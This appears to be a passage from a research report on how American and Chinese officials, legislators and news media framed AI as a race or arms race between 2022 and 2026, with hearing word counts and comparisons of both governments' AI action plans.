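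The initiative is a short statement of principles, much of it about safety, privacy and fairness. In it, the Chinese government asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI, and says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and the disruption of AI supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not mention an arms race or name the United States, the only country that had just widened its controls on AI chips when the initiative came out in October 2023.

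Most of the wording in these texts was older than the controls.

| Complaint | Use before October 2022 | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War and zero-sum thinking | Beijing's reply to American talk of competition, reported in 2019 | Mao's answer about the National Security Strategy, October 2022 |
| Hegemony | The 2021 position paper on military AI | Mao's first reaction to the chip rules, now as "technological hegemony" |
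| Overstretching national security | The 2021 position paper | Foreign ministry in 2022, commerce ministry in 2023 |
| Barriers to technology | "Man-made barriers" in the 2021 position paper | "Technological monopolies" and disrupted AI supply chains in the 2023 initiative |

Chinese diplomats had attached these complaints to a paper about weapons in 2021, but in 2023 Beijing made them part of a general programme for AI. Developing countries could support this programme, since few of them make advanced chips either. Claiming an equal right to develop AI also let Beijing state a goal rather than only object to "hegemony" and "bullying".

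A search for language about an AI race would miss most of these early protests. Mao's answer on 13 October contains "Cold War", "zero-sum" and "major power competition", but not "AI", so CSET's dictionary search would have found nothing in it. A broader search would have matched several terms, all of which Mao used critically.

### Newspapers and the arrival of ChatGPT

Researchers know less about how the controls changed the news. Jehangir argues in *News media goes over the top*, a commentary for an Australian university, that Western media put a "war framing" on the chip sanctions. One example is the headline "Joe Biden crushes Xi Jinping's precious semiconductor ambitions". Jehangir gives no count of such headlines, and the examples are about chips, trade and technology in general.

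A much larger content analysis covers 2,106 reports about Chinese digital technology, 1,019 from *The New York Times* and 1,087 from *The Wall Street Journal*. Coders gave each report one of four frames: competition (48 percent), threat (25 percent), confrontation (22 percent) or cooperation (5 percent). *The Wall Street Journal* used competition in 57 percent of its reports and *The New York Times* in 39 percent, but nearly half of the *Journal*'s competition reports concerned rivalry between multinational companies. Threat and confrontation together made up 54 percent of the reports in *The New York Times* and 40 percent in *The Wall Street Journal*.

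The study's stated period is 2016 to 2023, which would include the first year of the controls, but its yearly tables stop at 2020 and account for all 2,106 articles. Unless the years are mislabeled, the collection contains no articles from after October 2022. The tables also track only whether reports were positive, neutral or negative, not which frame they used. Negative reports in *The New York Times* rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 31 percent in 2017 and fell to 22 percent in 2020. The changes in tone were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level in either newspaper. The analysis does show that American newspapers often described Chinese technology as a threat or a rival before the controls. But its search terms also included 5G, cloud computing and other technologies, so its percentages are weak evidence about coverage of AI in particular.

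*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, also treats 2022 as a turning point, after which a zero-sum view of AI took over policy debate. The paper supports this mainly with statements from 2025, including speeches by American leaders and submissions by OpenAI and Google. These statements show how strong the language had become by then, but not when it changed.

Even in a well-dated collection, the effect of the chip rules would be hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than eight weeks later, on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles about AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months on either side of the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. If a constant 5 percent of them had described a race with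 China, the number would have grown from about 7 a month to 42, and a researcher who compared the periods before and after October could have credited the export controls with the whole increase.

Using shares would remove that error, but the larger difficulty would remain because the tone also changed. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one label for danger, such as risk, weapons or crime, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people then read 400 sentences with these labels. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found a similar rise. Much of the new worry was about fraud and abuse, or unspecified threats. Political and business leaders also appeared more often.

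Ryazanov and colleagues did not measure arms race language, so their results can't show whether it increased. But they found that ChatGPT brought more alarm and more politicians into the coverage, and both would make talk of a race more likely even without export controls. Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of the controls, because the "before" period includes the announcement of the rules and the weeks that followed.

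A researcher could look only at the weeks between the two events, when the 18 sites would have published roughly 230 articles about AI at the earlier rate. If the competition frame were as common as in CSET's two LexisNexis counts (1.4 and 6.5 percent), it would appear in about 3 to 15 of those articles, too few to detect anything but a very large change. A better test might compare coverage of AI with coverage of another technology that the United States restricted but that had no equivalent of ChatGPT.

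The order of events is easier to establish for official language. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead before the export controls took effect and before ChatGPT was released, so neither can explain his call. The essays and the commission's recommendation about AGI came after both. ChatGPT is the more likely reason they treated AGI as the new goal of the race, since it led people who had never thought about AGI to see it as close.

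## American language after DeepSeek, January 2025 to April 2026

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's models, The Hill reported, and published the model for others to use. Within about a week, its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). On 27 January, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion.

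Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's low reported training cost. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported that DeepSeek said it had trained R1 for less than $6 million, days after Trump had announced a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. The comparison made DeepSeek's spending look smaller than it was, because the figure leaves out earlier research. It also probably belongs to an earlier model, since Quartz gives a cost of $5.6 million for one released in December 2024. But American export controls were supposed to keep China well behind, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* treated R1 as a sign of how quickly China could get around them.

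DeepSeek's effect on American language is hard to measure because a new president, a Republican majority in the Senate and new committee chairmen all arrived in the same month. Some of these people had talked about a race for years, so the election may have influenced the official titles of 2025 as much as R1 did. DeepSeek did give American speakers a new example of China catching up, and they no longer had to quote a Chinese plan or a Russian president to make that argument.

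### "Wake-up call" and "Sputnik moment"

Trump responded on the evening of 27 January, in a speech to House Republicans in Florida. He used the language of a race, calling the release "a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". But he didn't treat the race as strictly zero-sum, since he also said that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development" because American companies could spend less and get the same result.

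David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that Americans could not be complacent. He also claimed that R1 proved Trump right to cancel President Biden's AI safety rules, which in his view had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

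The Cold War vocabulary came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate on 27 January but was fairly cautious. He said the announcement "has been called" a Sputnik moment and that without action from Congress "we are going to fall behind" (Schumer 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

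Schumer's next speech, apparently given the following day, was much more dramatic. In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he recalled that Sputnik started a space race "and America won", and said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind "everywhere". He called AGI the "ultimate goal" and said that China must not get there first. A congressional advisory commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI only two months earlier, and now a party leader was also treating AGI as the goal of the race. He wanted both parties to pass legislation and make the investments needed "for the U.S. to win".

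Some specialists rejected the Sputnik comparison. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that DeepSeek's models caused alarm but were not a turning point. A CSIS subtitle called R1 "Not a Sputnik Moment, But a New Chapter in the AI Race", rejecting the arms race comparison but still describing AI as a race.

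Members of Congress agreed on the race much more easily than on what to do about it. NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found both parties alarmed but no agreement on a response, and quoted Ted Cruz telling reporters, "We are in a global race for artificial intelligence." Seddiq's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that the Democratic senator Mark Warner wanted changes to the export controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the opposite view at a House hearing in April. "We won't beat China by copying China," he says in the institute's *Congress investigates threats from China's DeepSeek to U.S. national security*. He accepts the idea of an "AI Cold War" but says that export controls will not "bottle up" Chinese AI.

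DeepSeek's later models do not seem to have caused a second scare. In May 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce Department analysis had put V4 Pro, a newer DeepSeek model, only about eight months behind. This was a calmer response than a speech about Sputnik, though one example can't show that Washington had stopped worrying. Other measures were more alarming. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, from AEI, a conservative think tank, quotes a Stanford study of April 2026 as finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". With such different estimates available, speakers could choose the one that suited their request, as James Lewis had warned.

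### From "oversight" to "winning"

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a series of hearings titled "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the stories that participants, most of them from the technology industry, told about AI's past and future. On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee, by then chaired by Cruz, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The two committees have different jobs, so the different titles don't prove that the Senate as a whole had changed its mind. Cruz's own 2016 hearing is a fairer comparison, and its title didn't mention a race.

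In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz proposes to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and "secure U.S. dominance". His witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, all four urged a hands-off approach, a shift for Altman, who had asked the Senate for regulation two years earlier.

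The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, accepted the title but took winning to mean getting other countries to adopt American AI. She wanted policies that would ensure "our open AI standard wins the day", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Congress did not enact the measure. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but argues that a lead gained through deregulation would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Supporters could reply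 that the shrinking gap is why they want to go faster, so Abiri's argument also depends on his second point, that well-designed rules often do little to slow companies down.

### Counting words in the June 2025 hearing

Nobody appears to have published a count of the framing in Congress or in American news after 2020, the last year in the collection that Imbrie and colleagues searched. Among the nearest studies, Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, but the study is about hype and the articles date from the year before the generative AI boom. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis at Virginia Tech, sorted 300 randomly chosen articles from the same three newspapers into eight frames. At least seven of the eight concern other subjects, including jobs, misinformation, the environment and whether AI is a financial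 bubble. Leach looked for themes in the Senate hearings but did not count how often anyone spoke of a race.

One hearing gives an example of how the words were used. On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party met to discuss "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers 100 minutes, in which seven Republicans, seven Democrats and three witnesses spoke. The figures below come from a hand count of whole words in everything said aloud, excluding written testimony. The count for "race" includes one use as a verb and one reference to the race for the atomic bomb. The count for "win" includes "wins" and "winning" but not "victory", and two of its 28 uses concern war in general.

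| Speakers | "Race" | Of these, "arms race" | "Win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican members | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Democratic members | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Witnesses | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 4 | 28 |

Democrats and Republicans used "race" equally often, and three of the four mentions of an "arms race" came from Democrats. Ritchie Torres of New York used the phrase twice, and Seth Moulton of Massachusetts used it once, quoting an article he had written two years earlier. Republicans said "win" far more often, but eight of their fifteen uses came from Nathaniel Moran of Texas. With so few speakers, the totals depend heavily on individuals.

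Counting only "arms race" would understate the military language at the hearing, where speakers also mentioned the Cold War five times, the Manhattan Project four times and Sputnik once. The chairman, Republican John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and said, "We are in a new Cold War." His colleague Zach Nunn called AI "the new Cold War" and "the Manhattan Project of our generation". In the Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Moolenaar calls AI "the strategic technology" at the centre of this Cold War, but the transcript has "a strategic technology".

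The witnesses used the word "race" more carefully than the table suggests. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now leads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, used it ten times, mostly to argue that the country was in two races. The first was the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage. The second, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time", because people in any country might lose control of such a system. He wanted the United States to compete hard in the first and consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing about the second. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, quotes a summary by Peter Wildeford that keeps both of Beall's races and adds a third problem, mass unemployment.

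Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, never said "race". He used "competition" 14 times in his opening statement and asked the committee to think of the rivalry "for what it is: a competition". He meant a long rivalry with uncertain boundaries and no obvious end. He also wanted to slow China down, so he was not proposing a softer policy.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient" because the technology also had to be safe. Torres asked him whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy. Clark said it partly was, because private companies had developed the most advanced AI, but he liked the idea of keeping the most important resources in the United States.

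Beall thanked Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because it was important to be "strong in our language". He then told her that DeepSeek "absolutely is our Sputnik moment".

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about almost exactly this conversation. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked to what extent attention to safety might make the country lose the race. Clark said that there had been no trade-off so far and that carmakers had sold more cars by adding seat belts and airbags. When asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down, Mahnken answered, "Absolutely." He suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about risks in China.

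Mahnken offered this as a suspicion, but Chinese defence experts had been writing for years about the danger that AI could cause uncontrollable escalation. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* nevertheless restated his suspicion in the outlet's own voice, saying that China "likely has no such fears".

Nobody at the hearing denied there was a race, but the members drew different conclusions from it. Moulton said that "we have to win this race" and, in the same exchange, asked for an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked how the ban on state regulation would affect "winning this competition". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "a race for control and governance", which makes good oversight part of winning. Because the committee exists to study rivalry with China, its members probably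 use the language of a race more than most of Congress.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the language of a race moved from hearings into national policy when the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". In a passage quoted by Roll Call, the plan reads, "It is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Beijing issued its own plan the same month, using very different vocabulary.

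The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI mostly used the word "competition". Donald Trump's officials put "race" in the title of the government's main AI plan. The prize is also clearer than in Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech. According to the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Like the speech, it sets no point at which the race is won, because an ecosystem can always grow.

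In the plan, officials used the race to support conflicting policies. They wanted companies to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", but they also called for limits on trade. In a passage that the conservative economist Oren Cass later read aloud to Congress, they described denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". Yet a country that wants the largest ecosystem also has a reason to sell its chips as widely as possible. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Roll Call that Washington had not decided whether to keep China from developing the technology or to make it depend on American products.

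### "Arms race" in a hearing title

On 14 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". The title added the word "arms" and a named enemy to the language of the Cruz hearing's title eight months earlier, and Mast had a practical use for both additions.

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast says that AI can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first". He notes that his committee already reviews sales of fighter jets and missiles to other countries, and argues that advanced chips also shift military advantage. His AI Overwatch bill would give Congress a role in chip exports modelled on its role in arms sales. This extends the arms race framing to chips by treating them as arms, and depends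 on the step from civilian technology to armaments that Heather Roff had objected to in 2019.

He did leave room for civilian chips, saying that "not every chip sale is a military sale". He also said this race might be unlike others because AI helps to improve AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." This is a simpler form of one of the beliefs behind the race to AGI.

The witnesses agreed with Mast about chips, but not all of them adopted his vocabulary. Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, used "race" three times and "arms race" only when giving the hearing's title. Finer, who had been Biden's deputy national security adviser, defended the export controls of administrations from both parties. He wrote that his argument was "not a call for zero-sum competition" or for cutting all ties, although the contest over chips had been close to zero-sum since Sullivan's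 2022 speech. He also reported that Chinese officials had gradually moved technology restrictions to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan.

Matt Pottinger, who held Finer's post in Trump's first term, was blunter, warning in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) that "myths" were leading American policymakers towards "a losing path". The administration had by then allowed exports of some less advanced AI chips to China, so the Republican-run hearing, with a former Trump official as a witness, was partly an argument with the president. Cass made the same point more politely by quoting the administration's own plan.

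People had also come to see more at stake in winning than chips and standards. At the June hearing, Torres predicted that the first country to build superintelligence would "set the rules for the rest of the world". Chhabra (2025), who worked on national security at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that December that the leader in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order". At a hearing of his select committee in April 2026, Moolenaar said that China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", the South China Morning Post reported. Members also heard that American immigration and research policies might be holding the country back.

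### One premise, opposite requests

By early 2026 the phrase was routine. In January, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the country "is in an AI arms race with China" while discussing a bill about refineries for critical minerals. Roll Call collected examples that April and found that both parties used the race to argue for incompatible policies. The table includes several more examples from the June 2025 hearing.

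| Member | How they described the rivalry | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie, Republican | "AI arms race" | Presidential power to waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
| Andy Barr, Republican | "on the precipice of losing the AI race" | More coal power for data centres |
| Jake Ellzey, Republican | "the AI race with China" | Investment in advanced energy for data centres |
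| Brian Mast, Republican | "AI arms race" | Congressional oversight of chip exports |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | "America must lead the AI race" | Limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |
| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | "high-stakes arms race" | Tax credits for clean energy |
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | "we want to win the AI race" | No deep cuts to the agencies for technical standards and cybersecurity |
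| Shontel Brown, Democrat | "winning the AI race" | Apprenticeships and AI training for workers |

Barr and Torres both worried that China was building power stations faster than the United States. One concluded that America needed more coal and the other that it needed more solar power. The race framing can support either conclusion because it is an argument for building quickly, whatever the energy source. It does limit what people can ask for, since a member who thought the country should build fewer data centres would find it hard to use.

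Most of the Republicans in the table wanted fewer obstacles to building, and Guthrie argued for easier broadband permitting by comparing how fast the two countries had built high-speed railways. Support for tighter chip export controls crossed party lines. Meeks, a Democrat, accused the administration of using the controls as "a bargaining chip" in trade talks, and Mast, a Republican, also wanted them tightened. In March, Mast's committee approved a bill to require location checks on certain chips, which he said was about "winning the AI arms race".

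Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. His examples included overriding state laws, building infrastructure faster and tightening export controls. His argument seems right for most of the policies in the table. Better worker training or faster permitting would be a good or bad idea even if China had no AI industry. The argument is weaker for chip exports, because the rivalry is the reason for restricting them.

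In January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House hearing that saying "we've got to win the AI race with China" had become "commonplace". "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and asked what strategies lay behind it. Mark Esper had made a similar complaint in 2019, but Moore used his to ask for a plan. The White House had published one, called "Winning the Race", six months before the hearing.

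Voters seemed to have other concerns. In a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 80 percent were concerned about AI, and 70 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that the race was a more natural subject in Congress than outside it. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll in New Jersey, thought talk of China might make data centres more acceptable to Republican voters, many of whom blamed the centres for higher electricity prices. He doubted this would work, because politicians had asked for a similar sacrifice over the war in Iran and "voters by and large aren't buying that".

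## Chinese language after DeepSeek, January 2025 to April 2026

While American senators were comparing DeepSeek with Sputnik, China's foreign ministry passed up an easy chance to boast about it. On 10 February 2025, a reporter from the state newspaper China Daily asked the spokesman Guo Jiakun about the company's cheap, open model. His answer, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*, does not name DeepSeek or the United States. Guo said that China supported innovation by its companies and wanted AI to be open-source so that all countries could share the benefits. He also objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", an objection Chinese diplomats had been making since at least 2021.

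Two days later, an AFP reporter asked Guo about a speech in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, accused "authoritarian regimes" of using AI to control their citizens. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, Guo repeats much of his earlier answer almost word for word. The ministry evidently used one prepared text on AI to respond to both good news and accusations.

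At foreign minister Wang Yi's annual press conference on 7 March 2025, a reporter from the state broadcaster CGTN mentioned DeepSeek and asked about "competition" with the United States in science and technology. Wang did not use the word in his reply, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025). He put DeepSeek last in a list of Chinese achievements that began with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites, and said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He also used Jake Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence" to criticise Washington, rejected a technological "iron curtain" and offered to share China's innovations.

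Americans who cited the Manhattan Project also compared AI with a weapons programme, but they drew a different lesson. The United States built the bomb first, so the comparison suits an argument about winning. China was the fifth country to test one, and its leaders remember the achievement mainly because China managed it despite foreign pressure. Wang's list is therefore better evidence of self-reliance language than of race language. Counting the word "win" in his transcript would also be misleading, since it appears mostly as part of "win-win".

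### Proof that the controls had failed

State media made more of DeepSeek than the diplomats did, and their favourite theme was the failure of the American chip controls. Global Times' *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025), an editorial of 5 February, attributes the company's success to "sanctions driving innovation": Chinese engineers had fewer advanced chips, so they learned to do more with them. The paper placed China and the United States together "at the forefront" of AI and did not say that China had won. It warned Washington against a "zero-sum game" and proposed cooperation on ethical standards, data and cyberattacks. A Global Times article a week earlier had taken the same line, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*

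The editorial's argument is awkward for Beijing, because if blockades produce breakthroughs, China has little reason to demand an end to them. Beijing could avoid this problem by saying that the controls hurt China but did not work. The paper argued roughly this when it conceded, citing the American economist Tyler Cowen, that the controls had delayed China's access to hardware.

Other official voices presented DeepSeek as benefiting the world. Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity* (2025) quotes Lou Qinjian, a spokesman for the national legislature, as saying that its open models contributed "Chinese wisdom". In *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, an interview with the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Yao (2025) credited the company with breaking a monopoly on computing power. China's embassy in Australia said DeepSeek had "accelerated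 the democratization" of AI. China Media Project's *DeepSeek’s Democratic Deficit* quotes the embassy's claim and disputes it, arguing that the model has built-in Chinese official biases that users may not be able to train out.

Commentators without an official post were the most triumphant. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America’s invincibility in high tech" (*Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs*). Baptista and Diviggiano reported for Reuters that a military commentator, Chen Xi, declared that American containment had "completely failed". But at least one propaganda office tried to calm the celebration. Baptista and Diviggiano also described an essay by the provincial media office in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, which more than 100,000 people read. The office agreed that China could match or beat foreigners,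 but it criticised both gloomy and boastful commentators and asked readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism".

Chinese diplomats were less restrained on social media than at press briefings. Graphika, an American firm that analyses online networks, found that accounts belonging to diplomats, embassies and state media had spread the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance, according to Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*. The accounts posted on X, Facebook, Instagram and Chinese platforms. Graphika's *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* uses the word "race" to summarise these claims, but the accounts themselves may not have used it.

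A speech by Huang Kunming, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province, shows how easily local ambition can look like international rivalry. Huang told a provincial development conference that DeepSeek was "shaking up the American AI giants", and that Guangdong should take the lead among "many fierce competitors" and "secure victory in emerging fields". The competitors may well include other Chinese provinces, such as Zhejiang. MEMRI's *Chinese Media Praises Chinese AI Company DeepSeek* (2025), a press release from a Washington group that translates foreign media, used the last phrase in its headline without mentioning Guangdong, which makes it read like a call for national victory.

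Direct comparisons of the two countries' coverage are scarce. Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade site, published an analysis in which 26.9 percent of the coverage of DeepSeek came from the United States and 14.7 percent from China. According to the analysis, Chinese outlets tended to treat the company's success as a national victory and a challenge to American dominance, while American outlets worried more about competition. The percentages measure where the coverage came from, not how often each theme appeared, so they don't show how large the difference in framing was. Columbia Journalism Review found that much of the media coverage presented DeepSeek "through a geopolitical lens". Both accounts are plausible, but neither replaces an academic study with a defined sample. The closest such study is still Nguyen and Hekman's 2022 comparison of *The Washington Post* and the *South China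 Morning Post*.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo's second study session on AI; the first was in 2018. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, mentions neither DeepSeek nor the United States. Xi had spoken of "global science and technology competition" in 2018, but the word "competition" does not appear in the translation of the 2025 summary.

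The passage closest to race language describes what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", in CSET's translation. The English sounds more aggressive than the Chinese original issued by Xinhua (2025), 占领先机、赢得优势, which means roughly "seize the early opportunity and gain an advantage". CSET's translators render 优势 as "advantages" in the opening paragraph, where the word refers to China's system for mobilising national resources. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), China Daily's report for foreign readers, uses the business terms "first-mover advantage" and "competitive edge". In every version, however, Xi wants China to move early, so a strict coder could still mark the passage as race language.

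Most of Xi's urgency concerned self-reliance. He asked for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, and for a system of hardware and software that China could control. A country can be self-reliant and still be years behind its rival, or lead the world while depending on foreigners, as American AI companies do when they have their chips made in Taiwan. A researcher who counts every call for Chinese-made chips as talk of a race will therefore overstate how often Beijing describes one. Chip controls do connect self-reliance and the race, since a country whose supplies a rival can cut off has a reason to want its own. But Xi said in 2018, four years before the broad controls, that China should keep core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

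Xi was also more modest than the commentators who had celebrated in January. The Chinese text says China still had "shortcomings and weak points" (短板弱项) in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's English version lacks this sentence but includes the next one, about facing "disparities head-on".

Xinhua left out the rivalry with the United States, but foreign coverage included it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s Xi Calls for Self-Sufficiency in AI Development amid US Rivalry* said that China "vies with the US for supremacy". Specialists disagreed about the session in the DigiChina forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* (Webster, Loke and others). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read Xi's demand for domestic chips as a response to American controls and to fears that Washington was racing towards AGI. He concluded that for the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent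 researcher, thought Beijing saw a competition it could win through widespread use of AI, without racing to AGI. Helen Toner of CSET was struck mainly by how little had changed from earlier Party statements, and noted that the summary mentions neither AGI nor large language models.

Toner's reading requires the least guesswork. Triolo may be right about the leaders' motives, and the chip controls make his view plausible, but "supremacy" is his own word. Loke's interpretation fits the plan the government published four months later.

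Several contributors were more interested in Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, wrote that Chinese leaders had not previously described AI's risks in those terms. Xi asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. His remarks were part of a Chinese discussion of AI's risks. Two months later, Thomas Mahnken said in Congress that he suspected China was not having such a "parallel conversation".

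### Two action plans in July 2025

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Three days later the Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The American plan's introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its first three sentences contain "race" three times, once in reference to the space race, and "win" or "won" twice.

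The opening of the Chinese plan describes AI as a new field of human development and an international public good, a phrase Xi had used in April. It then refers to promises governments made at the United Nations the year before. The opening contains no equivalent of "race", "competition" or "win".

Much of this contrast reflects the plans' intended readers rather than differences between the two governments. The American plan was for federal agencies, companies and voters, while the Chinese plan was for foreign governments, which were unlikely to sign up to help China win. The American plan is more fairly compared with *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus plan, which China's State Council published on 26 August and addressed to provincial governments and its own ministries.

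The opening of the AI Plus plan also does not frame AI as a race. In the first paragraph, China's State Council asks for the "broad and deep integration" of AI with the economy and society, and promises a leap in "productive forces", a Marxist term for labour, tools and technology. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumer spending, public welfare, government and global cooperation.

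The main targets in the Chinese text of the AI Plus plan are for how many people and organisations use AI, whereas the 2017 plan set targets for China's standing relative to other countries.

| Year | Target in the 2017 plan | Target in the AI Plus plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | None |
| 2027 | None | New smart devices and AI agents in more than 70 percent use |
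| 2030 | World-leading overall | More than 90 percent use |
| 2035 | None | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

China could meet every target in the right-hand column while the United States stayed ahead, and both countries could meet them at once. A possible exception is the target of integrating AI with the six fields 率先 ("first" or "taking the lead") by 2027. The word could mean ahead of other countries or only ahead of other parts of the economy.

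The two governments' language thus differs less when they are speaking to similar audiences, but it still differs. When each addressed its own officials in the summer of 2025, the American government opened by describing a race, while the Chinese government opened with the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

### The Five-Year Plan and *People's Daily*

Chinese plans still used the language of ranking. In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the Five-Year Plan of 2026 to 2030 called on the country to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications. The 2017 plan had used the same military metaphor for the technology itself, so the goal had moved from inventing AI to using it in industry. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET posted in translation in January 2026, includes the goal of a "globally leading" open-source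 ecosystem and also promises "Chinese solutions" for the development of AI, combining the aim of leading with an offer to share.

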